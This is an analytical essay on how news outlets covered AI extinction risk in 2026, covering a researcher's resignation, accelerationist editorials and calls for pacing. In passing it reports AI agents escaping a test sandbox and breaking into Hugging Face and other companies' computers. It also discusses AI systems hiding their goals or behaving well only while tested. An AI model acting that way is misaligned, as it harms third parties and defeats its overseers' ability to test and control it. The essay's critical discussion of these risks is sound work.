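Television also gave time to sceptics. On 26 June, Amanpour and Company's *Doom Trolling* (2026) featured the computer scientist Cal Newport for 18 minutes. He argued that AI leaders were misleading people by spreading fear about their own products. A month later, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including co-founders of Anthropic, signed a letter asking the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. The letter followed reports that two OpenAI models had escaped from a sandbox, a closed environment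 for testing software.

### September 2026, day by day

According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI announced on Tuesday 8 September that an unreleased model had solved a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. That evening, Pacific time, the 27-year-old researcher Jacob Coxon posted seven messages on X. He wrote that he had resigned from Anthropic because neither it nor his previous employer, OpenAI, was acting responsibly. He said both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and were "gambling with our lives". He added that AI's developers sincerely thought it might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

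The thread's spread was at least partly planned. Coxon had given *The Wall Street Journal* an exclusive before posting it, according to Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*. In *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, the marketing trade site ContentGrip described the exclusive and the thread together as effectively a coordinated announcement that Anthropic did not control.

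Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly less than 90 minutes after Coxon's post about the end of the decade. "Jacob is correct here," he wrote, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for keeping superintelligence aligned with human wishes.

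More colleagues joined in overnight and on Wednesday 9 September. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) collected their posts, including three from Anthropic staff. Anna Wang said the view was common among her peers, Drake Thomas insisted that he and others were scared and not doing clever marketing, and the researcher Joe Benton called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

This agreement made the story much harder to dismiss as one man's grievance. Earlier resignations had mostly embarrassed OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) pointed out, while Anthropic had presented itself as the company most concerned with safety. The agreement was good evidence that the fear inside the company was sincere, but the replies contained little to help readers judge whether it was justified.

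The broadcast interviews also took place on Wednesday. Coxon told Anderson Cooper on CNN that he was less afraid of what the models could do now than of AI that made itself more intelligent. On BBC *Newsnight*, Hinton called a 10% chance of extinction a reasonable estimate. On American public television, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter explained the story in PBS News Hour's seven-minute *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026). Democratic and Republican politicians responded within about two days.

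By Thursday 10 September, Coxon had also spoken to *Wired* and *Time*, the singer Sheryl Crow had urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously, and journalists had started writing about the reaction. Zeteo headlined its collection of statements "Here Are 9 AI Experts Warning It Could Kill Us All Very Soon". Some of the statements were weaker than the headline. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of "literal extinction", but that AI could go badly in several ways.

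On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published an essay arguing for pacing AI development. He wrote "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him", and a software blogger used the line for the title of *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026). The blogger concluded that the dispute had never been about the facts, since Amodei accepted most of the criticism and still planned to keep building. By Monday, Altman and Musk were also calling for slower development. Within a week, the story had shifted from an employee's accusation against two AI companies to company heads asking for restraint.

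### Why did this warning spread so far?

Coxon's thread had 115 million views by Wednesday and 169 million by the following Sunday, about 28 times as many as Leike's resignation post. Lichtenberg treated the first 100 million views as 100 million accounts, but X counts how often a post appears on a screen, so it can count the same person more than once, and many people may have scrolled past the thread.

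Coxon told *Wired* that his own explanation was timing. AI agents had recently escaped from test environments, and in one case OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Readers who had found the idea of out-of-control AI abstract in 2023 now had an example of it.

Lichtenberg emphasises the growing opposition to data centres, which reached a majority in American polls in February and March 2026. People who already disliked the industry may have been readier to believe the worst about it. He also suggests an *availability cascade*, which the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described as a process in which a claim seems more plausible each time people repeat it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so the size of the audience doesn't show whether Coxon was right.

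A handful of resignations is too few to choose between these explanations. Sharma left the same company and used the same website seven months earlier, but reached less than a hundredth of Coxon's audience. However, Coxon also wrote more plainly, had the backing of a national newspaper and got public support from senior colleagues within hours. Any of these could explain part of the difference.

### How long had Coxon worked at Anthropic?

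News reports seemed to disagree about Coxon's experience. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that he had spent three years doing research at both companies. Other outlets wrote that he had been at Anthropic for only a few months.

Both are correct. Coxon had written that he spent three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, which a hurried reader could easily take to mean three years at each. He joined OpenAI in 2023 and moved to Anthropic in 2026. In Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), he said he had spent four months at Anthropic, two months short of what he needed to receive any shares.

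Supporters could use Coxon's short stay at Anthropic to show that he had given up money, and critics could use it to question how much he knew. He had no Anthropic shares to profit from, but he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had spent only four months at Anthropic, but had worked in the industry for three years. He also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, and that he worried about what the race would lead it to do. That is much milder than "neither company is acting responsibly", and it deserved as much prominence as the dispute about his employment.

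### What critics said about the coverage

The first common complaint was that Coxon offered nothing to act on. In the *Fortune* article *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, Forlini (2026) wrote that Coxon had named no project to shut down, no leaders who should resign and no law to pass, and had released no emails or screenshots. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear".

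In Entman's terms, Coxon used the thread to define a problem, identify a cause and make a moral judgement, but offered little remedy. Forlini was right that this left the public anxious and with little to do. But her demand for documents suits an accusation of past negligence better than a forecast. There can be no screenshots of a superintelligence that does not exist yet, though reporters can investigate a company's safety plans, or the lack of them.

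The journalist Karl Bode was angrier. In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control* (2026), he accused a press that depends on advertising of hysteria over an unsubstantiated claim, and said that words such as "corruption" and "deregulation" were missing from the coverage. Ten days later, in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'* (2026), he criticised *The New York Times* for presenting the resignation as a "rebellion" that would "change everything". He wrote that nothing had changed and that no AI regulation in the public interest had passed. He also objected that reporters had not asked Coxon how he voted, after Coxon said on Fox News that he admired Donald Trump's deal-making.

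Bode had a point about the missing evidence, since most of the quoted researchers stated a belief or a probability without explaining how they reached it. But he misdescribed their beliefs. He said Coxon thought that software could soon gain "full human-level awareness", whereas the posts that Zeteo reproduced are about superintelligence that improves itself, which would not need to be conscious to be dangerous. Bode also dismissed the people giving the warning as lacking experience and credentials, which is hard to say of Hinton. And sixteen days was too short to judge whether new laws would follow.

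It is also unclear whether news outlets generally write about AI as if it had a mind. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* (2026) examined 18,032 articles from 2022 to 2024 and found that such language was present but not dominant. Those articles predate the September coverage, so they can't show whether Bode was right about it.

*The Irish Times* published several columns on the subject that month. O'Connell (2026) argued in *For 10 years I’ve listened to people say AI will kill us* that apocalyptic ideas feed a cycle of hype and help the industry raise money. Linehan (2026) wrote in *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?* that the coverage left readers "uncomfortably short on answers".

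Some forecasts also changed as they were repeated. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) combined two separate claims in its headline. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% was for the next decade, which runs to 2036. The 2030 date came from Coxon, who had attached no probability to it. The column was partly a joke about pensions, but a 10% risk in under four years is much more alarming than the same risk over ten. The blogger paddo similarly misreported Hubinger's estimate as "over 10% this decade".

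### October to December 2026

The subject stayed in the opinion pages after September, at least in Ireland. On 26 October The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) placed the fear of AI in a long tradition of predictions that the world will soon end. Such comparisons are a fair reminder that people have often been wrong about doomsday, but they can't show whether a particular new danger is real.

In early December a coalition of technology companies urged a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. Jennifer O'Connell (2026), in *AI warnings sound like a drunk on a street corner*, treated the warning as that week's "doomsday klaxon". Her complaint, similar to Forlini's in September, was that the people who give these warnings never seem able to name specific projects or companies that could be shut down.

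This warning, however, concerned encryption, not human extinction, and it came with a definite remedy. After three months of headlines about the end of the world, a columnist could group a technical security notice with warnings of extinction.

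## How do outlets make the case for acceleration?

Outlets that make the case for building AI fast argue that it will bring large gains in health, science and economic growth, and that people will die or stay poor if those gains are delayed. They also argue that a rival country, nearly always China, will not slow down too. They conclude that slowing down is riskier than carrying on.

Writers can make either half of this argument alone, because the first two steps would hold even if only one country were developing AI, and the third would matter even if AI never cured anything. When Amodei called for pacing in September 2026, the *Washington Free Beacon*, *The Wall Street Journal* and a *Washington Post* columnist all responded by citing China.

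Accelerationists also disagree about the danger. Some think it is tiny or imaginary, so they see any delay as a pure loss. Others accept that AI might escape control but think China winning the race would be worse. The second position needs more support, because its defenders have to show that a slowdown would make America lose its lead, that a Chinese lead would be worse than a greater chance of losing control, and that the race doesn't make losing control much more likely.

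### From Andreessen's essays to Vance's speech

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, published "Why AI Will Save the World" on 6 June 2023, a week after the extinction statement. He promised every child a patient AI tutor and every scientist an AI collaborator. He called the fear that AI would kill everyone a category error, arguing that software has no evolved drive to survive. Near the end, he called a Chinese victory in AI the "single greatest risk". The essay contains all four steps, along with the claim that the danger is imaginary.

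That October, in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", he restated the second step as an accusation: slowing AI would cause deaths, and letting people die whom AI could have saved was "a form of murder". He also listed "existential risk" among the ideas he called enemies.

Andreessen was by then associated with "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a label that a few pseudonymous Twitter users had coined in 2022. The name mocks effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. Many of its members worry about extinction from AI. In December 2023, *Forbes* revealed that the best-known e/acc account, "Beff Jezos", belonged to the physicist Guillaume Verdon. Verdon argued from thermodynamics that the growth of intelligence is a natural process that people should speed up. Newspaper editorials rarely use that argument, and national rivalry has proved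 much easier to explain to readers.

The US vice-president, JD Vance, made a version of the case at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. The first summit in the series had been about safety, but Vance said that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill a young industry, and he suspected established companies of wanting rules that would shut out competitors. He added that not every safety concern should be dropped. His speech was an attempt to change the agenda more than an argument about risk, since he neither denied the danger nor argued that racing was worth it.

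By September 2026 other powerful people were making the same case more bluntly. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the AI chip company Nvidia, told a San Francisco conference to "run as fast as you can", according to a *Guardian* report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves.

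### "Shut up and code"

On 14 September, two days after Amodei's essay, the conservative news site *Washington Free Beacon* published an editorial headlined "Hey Dario: Shut Up And Dribble" (Washington Free Beacon, *Hey Dario*, 2026). The headline echoes the television host Laura Ingraham, who told the basketball player LeBron James to "shut up and dribble" in 2018 after he criticised President Trump. The insult fits Amodei badly because he was writing about the product his company makes, not commenting on a subject outside his work as James had.

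The editors begin by saying that Anthropic's CEO "must be the most annoying CEO in the country" and calling him an effective altruist, without explaining the term. They quote two sentences of his essay, call the rest interminable, and mention his dispute with the Department of War over military use of the company's models. Nothing in this opening addresses whether AI could escape control.

These outlets rely on David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, for an argument. Sacks told Amodei to stop if he wanted to, without asking for permission, a suspension of antitrust law or a new approval process. He said that AI companies already have good reasons to be careful, because they would be liable for a damaging cyberattack and because customers avoid models that behave unpredictably.

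This is the most substantial part of the editorial. It works fairly well for cyberattacks but much less well for extinction, because a company can pay compensation only up to what it is worth, and nobody could sue after an extinction.

The advice that one laboratory should stop on its own also does not address Amodei's problem, which Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had described in July. In this prisoner's dilemma, each laboratory does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everybody slowed down. A laboratory that stops alone loses its place. Even James Pethokoukis, a strong supporter of faster growth, wrote in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 43* that he did not expect profit-seeking companies to act on their own if government didn't lead.

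Near the end, the editors write that cooperating with China on pacing "would mean ceding the American edge", but they don't explain why a slowdown that bound both countries would favour one of them. They add, "That's also a risk", and the word "also" is their only hint that Amodei's fear might have some basis.

They then borrow a comparison from John Podhoretz, the editor of *Commentary*. In October 1945 Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the building of the atomic bomb, confessed to President Truman that he had blood on his hands. Truman later called him a "crybaby scientist". The editors mention that Oppenheimer wanted international control of atomic energy and imply that Truman was too sensible to support it. But Truman's own government proposed it at the United Nations in June 1946, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan. The Soviet rejection would have been a better precedent for the editors,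 because it shows that a rival can refuse.

The editorial mentions no benefits of AI, such as cures or economic growth, and the editors never say how large they think the danger is. Their two remedies also conflict. They agree with Sacks that Amodei should stop if he is so worried, but they end by telling the industry to "shut up and code". If Anthropic stopped, America would lose some of the lead that the second remedy is meant to protect.

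### Larger outlets

*The Wall Street Journal* had published a more careful editorial the day before. According to the summary in *AI 속도조절?* by the Korean journalist 이 (2026), the *Journal*'s editors accepted that technology founders sincerely fear AI agents acting outside human control, and agreed that people must control machines. They cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. But they found the company heads' motives unclear, worried that pacing AI development could become a cartel, and thought Xi Jinping would treat an American slowdown as a chance to overtake the United States. They concluded that efforts to make AI safer must not increase the risk of handing leadership to China.

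In this version of the case for acceleration, the danger is real but losing the race may be worse. The editorial sets a condition on pacing but doesn't rule it out, so classifying it as "accelerationist" would stretch the category a little.

Marc Thiessen (2026) went further in *The AI danger that matters most?*, a signed *Washington Post* column that gives his view and not necessarily the newspaper's. He wrote that the "real AI threat to humanity" was that Americans might panic, slow AI development and lose to China. He argued that America could always have closed a Cold War missile gap by building more missiles, but that a lead in AI would keep growing because better AI helps to build the next AI. He quoted Chris Brose, president of Anduril, a defence company that sells AI weapons systems, as saying that a country that fell behind could never catch up.

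People who fear extinction also start from the premise that AI could improve itself rapidly. If it can do so fast enough to make a rival's lead permanent, it may also improve too fast for its makers to check what it is doing. Thiessen is inconsistent in using self-improvement to argue that coming second would be fatal but ignoring it when he considers the danger of coming first.

In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, published on the British opinion site UnHerd, Leavy (2026) argued that a country could win the AI race either by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight models that the rest of the world builds on. Anyone can download and modify these models. Amodei wanted inspections, tests before release and an owner who could withdraw a faulty model. Nobody can withdraw a model that strangers have already copied, so Leavy thought the plan would cripple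 American open models while China's Qwen, with three billion downloads in six months, took the market. Even Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate an attack on its own systems, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models. It's About Compute*. Leavy has found a real drawback of Amodei's plan, but a supporter of precaution would reply that they worry about open models precisely because nobody can withdraw them.

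Some who do not oppose pacing also use race language. In July a *New York Times* editorial, reprinted by a regional newspaper in *Editorial roundup* (2026), urged America not to squander its lead in AI chips. Four months before Amodei's essay, his own company, Anthropic, said in *2028* (2026) that it was essential for the US and its allies to stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party. ChinAI's newsletter post *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares such statements to religious dogma. These statements also made it easy to answer Amodei with arguments that his company had helped to spread.

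### How common is the race frame?

The best count of how American news frames AI is *Contending Frames* (Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues, 2021), though it is old. It was done for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and it measured four frames. The researchers searched 7.9 million articles published by 325 sources between 2012 and 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then used software to look for phrases typical of each frame, such as "arms race" or "Sputnik" for the competition frame and "AI revolution" for the gold rush frame.

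| Frame | Future it describes | Uses, 2012–2020 | Uses in 2020 | Peak as a share of AI articles | Share from three press-release services |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Countries or companies race each other | 1,702 | 728 | 2015 | 30% |
| World Without Work | AI replaces human workers | 688 | 301 | 2015 | 11% |
| Economic Gold Rush | AI makes the world much richer | 670 | 337 | 2018 | 45% |
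| Killer Robots | Weapons choose and attack targets unsupervised | 480 | 96 | 2015 | 8% |

Competition was the most common of the four frames, used about as often in 2020 as the other three combined. But only 2.6% of the AI articles contained any of them. Most of the rest were about products, share prices and company news.

The last column, calculated from the study's counts for individual sources, shows that much of the enthusiasm counted as media coverage came directly from the industry. PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, which distribute announcements that companies pay for, supplied almost a third of the competition frames and nearly half of the gold rush frames. The order was different in *The New York Times*, which used Killer Robots 121 times, competition 105 times and the gold rush only 7 times.

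The competition figure includes business rivalry, so it does not measure fear of China. Google was the organisation that these articles mentioned most. The software counted competition only when a phrase about it appeared within 20 characters, or three or four words, of a mention of AI. Imbrie and colleagues checked 250 articles and found six that should have counted. At that rate, the search missed about 2,900 articles, nearly as many as it found. The database also lacked *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*.

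The study is of little use for the history of existential risk, because the search phrases for Killer Robots included both "existential risk" and terms from the campaign against autonomous weapons. An article can also describe an arms race in order to condemn it. Imbrie and colleagues themselves worried that so much talk of competition would make it harder for countries to cooperate on safety.

### How good is the evidence for the benefits?

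Some of the case for acceleration is very good. Two of the creators of AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the shapes of proteins, won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. In a 71-patient trial published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, researchers tested a drug designed with AI on people with a deadly scarring disease of the lungs. On one of the three dosing schedules, patients gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while patients on a placebo lost 20. The trial was small and mainly tested safety, but the result is promising.

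A supporter of pacing can welcome all of this. AlphaFold does one job and nobody expects it to take over the world, so a cap on the most advanced general systems need not affect it. In *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?*, Parrack (2026) considers a slowdown in frontier research alone, with companies free to keep deploying the AI they have. But the Navier–Stokes result of September 2026 came from an unreleased OpenAI model, so such a slowdown would probably have delayed it.

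Andreessen's charge of murder can be tested with arithmetic. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7% of everyone alive. If advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, which is far too generous an assumption, a year's delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. The delay would still save more lives than it lost if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.7 percentage points. For someone who puts that chance at 10%, as Hinton does, the extra year would have to remove about a fourteenth of the risk. If the chance is only 0.1%, a year's delay would lose more lives than it saved, even if it removed the risk entirely.

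This counts only people alive now. Bostrom, who also counted future generations, calculated in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Either way, an accelerationist who accepts that the danger is substantial has to argue that a slowdown would not reduce it, and the *Free Beacon*'s editors don't make that argument.

Imbrie and colleagues noticed that some gold-rush articles quote the highest growth forecasts without the lowest ones or the caveats. Such forecasts vary widely. In 2023 economists at Goldman Sachs predicted that generative AI would raise world output by 7% over ten years. The Nobel laureate Daron Acemoglu estimated in 2024 that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% over a decade.

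Acemoglu has since admitted, in *AI's economic reckoning*, that the acceleration in AI's abilities around the start of 2026 surprised him, though he still doubts the predictions about entry-level jobs. Pethokoukis, an optimist, expects a period of winners and losers before the large gains come. In *The pause before the gale*, published in Faster, Please!, he cites a note in which Morgan Stanley says productivity growth may be close to a turning point.

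Even under the Goldman forecast, a short pause looks affordable. The forecast implies that AI adds about 0.7% to world output each year, so a six-month delay would leave output about 0.35% lower than otherwise, or about $400 billion a year. That is a good reason to object to a pause if the risk of extinction is negligible, but hardly a reason to accept a serious risk.

### Past scares about technology

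Andreessen's 2023 essay described the fear of AI as one of many moral panics about new technology. Accelerationists often cite nuclear power as an example of the harm done by giving in to such a panic, and they have some evidence. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha found in 2022 that Germany replaced much of the power from its closed nuclear plants with fossil fuels, and that the extra air pollution killed people.

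But a list of false alarms proves little unless it also includes the warnings that proved right. In 1960 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better data. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, very few of them American. Biologists paused some genetic engineering experiments in 1974, agreed on safety rules the next year and resumed, and the biotechnology industry still grew. In August 2026 Sacks accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American licensing offices notorious for their queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that plenty of industries thrive under safety regulation.

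Supporters of acceleration might even want more caution for selfish reasons. In *Going faster will only slow AI down* (The Straits Times, 2026), John Thornhill warned that a disaster could provoke public fury and an excessive regulatory response. The history of nuclear power supports his warning, since accidents did at least as much as campaigners to stop countries from building reactors.

### Would slowing down hand the lead to China?

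Parrack argues that slowing down AI research would not lose America its lead over China, because its main advantage is hardware. He estimates that the US has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, a lead of several years, but is only a few months ahead in research. A slowdown would put only the research lead at risk. Parrack assumes that slowing down would be good for safety, and considers only whether America could do it without losing its lead.

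But the hardware advantage has not kept China far behind. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three, while Washington was tightening its controls on chip exports. If nine times the computing power gives the United States a lead of only two or three months, the advantage is smaller than Parrack suggests.

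The same figures count against Thiessen and Brose's warning that a country that falls behind can never catch up, because China was behind and has nearly caught up. The Asia Society analysis also questions whether the race has a finish line, noting that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. Brose could answer that self-improving AI will break the pattern, which past data can't rule out.

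The argument that China would race ahead if America slowed down also depends on how China closed the gap. The Trump administration has accused China of reverse-engineering American models, and the Washington Examiner's *The US-China AI war heats up* (2026) described China's methods as "highly suspicious". If Chinese companies keep up largely by copying, slower American progress would give them less to copy, and they would slow down too. That makes the argument harder to make for an outlet that accuses China of stealing its progress.

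Much of the case for acceleration depends on whether China would agree to slow down. In *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), the free-market American Enterprise Institute (AEI) treats reciprocal Chinese restraint as something Washington must secure if it wants to control the pace of AI. The first responses from China were discouraging. The state-backed *Global Times* called Amodei's essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). Two days later, Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who thought Amodei and his American opponents shared the goal of containing China.

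American columnists said the plan would benefit China, while Chinese editors saw it as an attack on their country. A year earlier, in an article summarised in Slashdot's *Fear Drives the AI 'Cold War' Between America and China*, the former US government analyst Paul Triolo had said that an arms race becomes a "self-fulfilling prophecy" when neither side can trust the other to observe any limits. On that view, each editorial insisting that China will never slow down makes it slightly harder to find out whether China would.

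## How do outlets make the case for caution or pacing?

Outlets that make the case for caution argue that companies may soon build AI they can't control, and that humanity might not get a second try. Engineers usually learn from accidents, as when they study a crashed aircraft and make the next one safer. Nobody could do that after an accident that killed everyone or permanently took control away from people, so the safety work has to come first. These outlets conclude that someone has to limit the speed of development, because companies are improving AI faster than they are learning to control it.

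People who accept the case for caution still disagree about the remedy. Some want to stop, some want to pause until developers can show that the next step is safe, and some want to continue more slowly. Headline writers often reduce all three to "slow down".

### Stop, pause or pace

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case for stopping in *TIME* on 29 March 2023. He had not signed the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, because he thought its demands were too modest. He wrote that if anyone built superhuman AI under anything like current conditions, everyone on Earth would most likely die. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies, and said countries should be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. He considered a single exception,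 for AI trained only on biology.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares gave the full argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Engineers build a modern AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until its output scores well, and nobody can read the resulting goals from the numbers. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People then invented sweeteners that supply none. An AI system could likewise behave as its developers intend during training but pursue quite different goals once it has more options. If it were also far more capable than people, it would take the resources it needed, and humanity would die as a side effect.

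The weakest part of the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is its certainty, which several reviewers attacked. Developers may be unable to guarantee that an AI system will have good goals, but that doesn't make fatal goals almost certain. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that very few of the goals a system could have would leave people alive and well, so even goals close to the intended ones would be fatal.

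Others have turned the demand to stop into policy proposals. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty and argues that halting the race would need the cooperation of every relevant company and government. *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), an expert essay published by Imagining the Digital Future, says extinction could be more likely than not and calls for an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

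Supporters of a pause would let development resume only after developers had shown that it was safe, much as a drug company has to test a medicine before selling it. The 2025 letter against superintelligence took this position, as did Paul Christiano, who helped to invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that in November 2026 he said AI might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. It is hard to decide what would count as proof of safety, because a system that behaves well in a test may have recognised that it was being tested. If no evidence could be enough, the pause would be permanent.

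Pacing does not require development to stop, but its supporters disagree about how much to slow it. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, thinks people can delay superintelligence but not prevent it, and proposed in July 2026 to delay it until 2040. Amodei, by contrast, talks of gaining a year or two.

### Amodei's two essays

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) begins with the benefits of AI. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

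He then gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process called *recursive self-improvement*. He feared that AI's progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second was his alarm at OpenAI's July incident, in which AI agents attacked other companies' computers.

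Amodei had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time. The models were too weak to deceive or scheme, so studying them to prevent such behaviour would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Today's models misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from. What researchers would do with the time is a good question to ask of any proposed pause, but it covers only laboratory research. A campaigner could reply that three years would also have been useful for negotiating treaties and training inspectors.

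His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much like that of an employee.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

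*The New York Times* reported that Amodei had called for a "global slowdown", in an article quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). "Slowdown" is fair, since he wrote that companies must improve their models more slowly. But only the third step he proposed is global, and Anthropic committed itself only to the first. That step would slow development only if the evaluators found a problem and somebody acted on it.

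Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, criticised that first step. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervision works because the law requires it. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, and predicted that if they worked beside much better-paid Anthropic staff, they would end up applying for jobs at Anthropic. He compared them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

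Amodei had already asked governments to impose the same step on other companies, and in November he proposed legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists its five elements. Companies would have to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and host outside evaluators on their premises. The law would also set speed limits, to keep AI from completely taking over its own improvement, and would pace frontier development as a whole. Under one proposed limit, companies would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A law would deal with Karpf's first objection, though evaluators could still hope for a job at the company they inspect.

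In the sequel, Amodei also rejects campaigners' calls for a halt. He calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great and that safe AI is possible. He objects to treating the risk as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds, arguing that it depends on how people build and govern AI. Yudkowsky could agree that the risk depends on people's choices and say that the best choice is not to build AI.

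### The employees' letter

The July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* said that the leading companies believe they may be close to automating AI research, which could make AI improve faster than people can understand or control it. It added that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. The signatories therefore wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing.

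Employees of AI companies asked the government for the means to slow AI development, but did not yet ask for a slowdown. Several headline writers missed the difference. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a reprinted CNN report, opens by saying that staff urged the government to slow AI development, and gives the milder request in the next paragraph. Notebookcheck's headline, *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*, likewise contradicts the article's first sentence, in which staff ask for tools to slow AI "if necessary".

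*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) conveys the request accurately in a twelve-word headline. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) refers to tools to slow development "if it ever becomes necessary". The counts differ because people were still signing.

The looser headlines had some basis in the personal comments published with the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wrote that people must coordinate to slow it in order to survive. OpenAI itself was far more guarded, saying that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future", in a statement reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

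### Why begin with the benefits?

The letter opens with the claim that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future", and presents extra time as a way to realise AI's potential. Both of Amodei's essays begin with medicine. Starting with the benefits separates pacing from a ban and lets people who build AI endorse it without condemning their own work. It also answers the accelerationist charge that delay causes deaths, because a disaster could kill more people and end the progress too. The companies also have commercial reasons to talk about benefits.

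Amodei's optimism, however, makes delay harder to justify. The more benefit he expects from AI, the more people would lose from a year's delay, and the more that delay would have to reduce the danger to be worthwhile. A writer who expects few benefits doesn't have this problem, but will persuade fewer of the people who do expect them.

### What surveys of researchers measure

In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). One question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Answers ranged from 0% to 100%, and the very high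 ones raised the mean well above the median.

Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. In the same team's newer survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half did. The increase may be large or very small, depending on which of the earlier questions is the right comparison.

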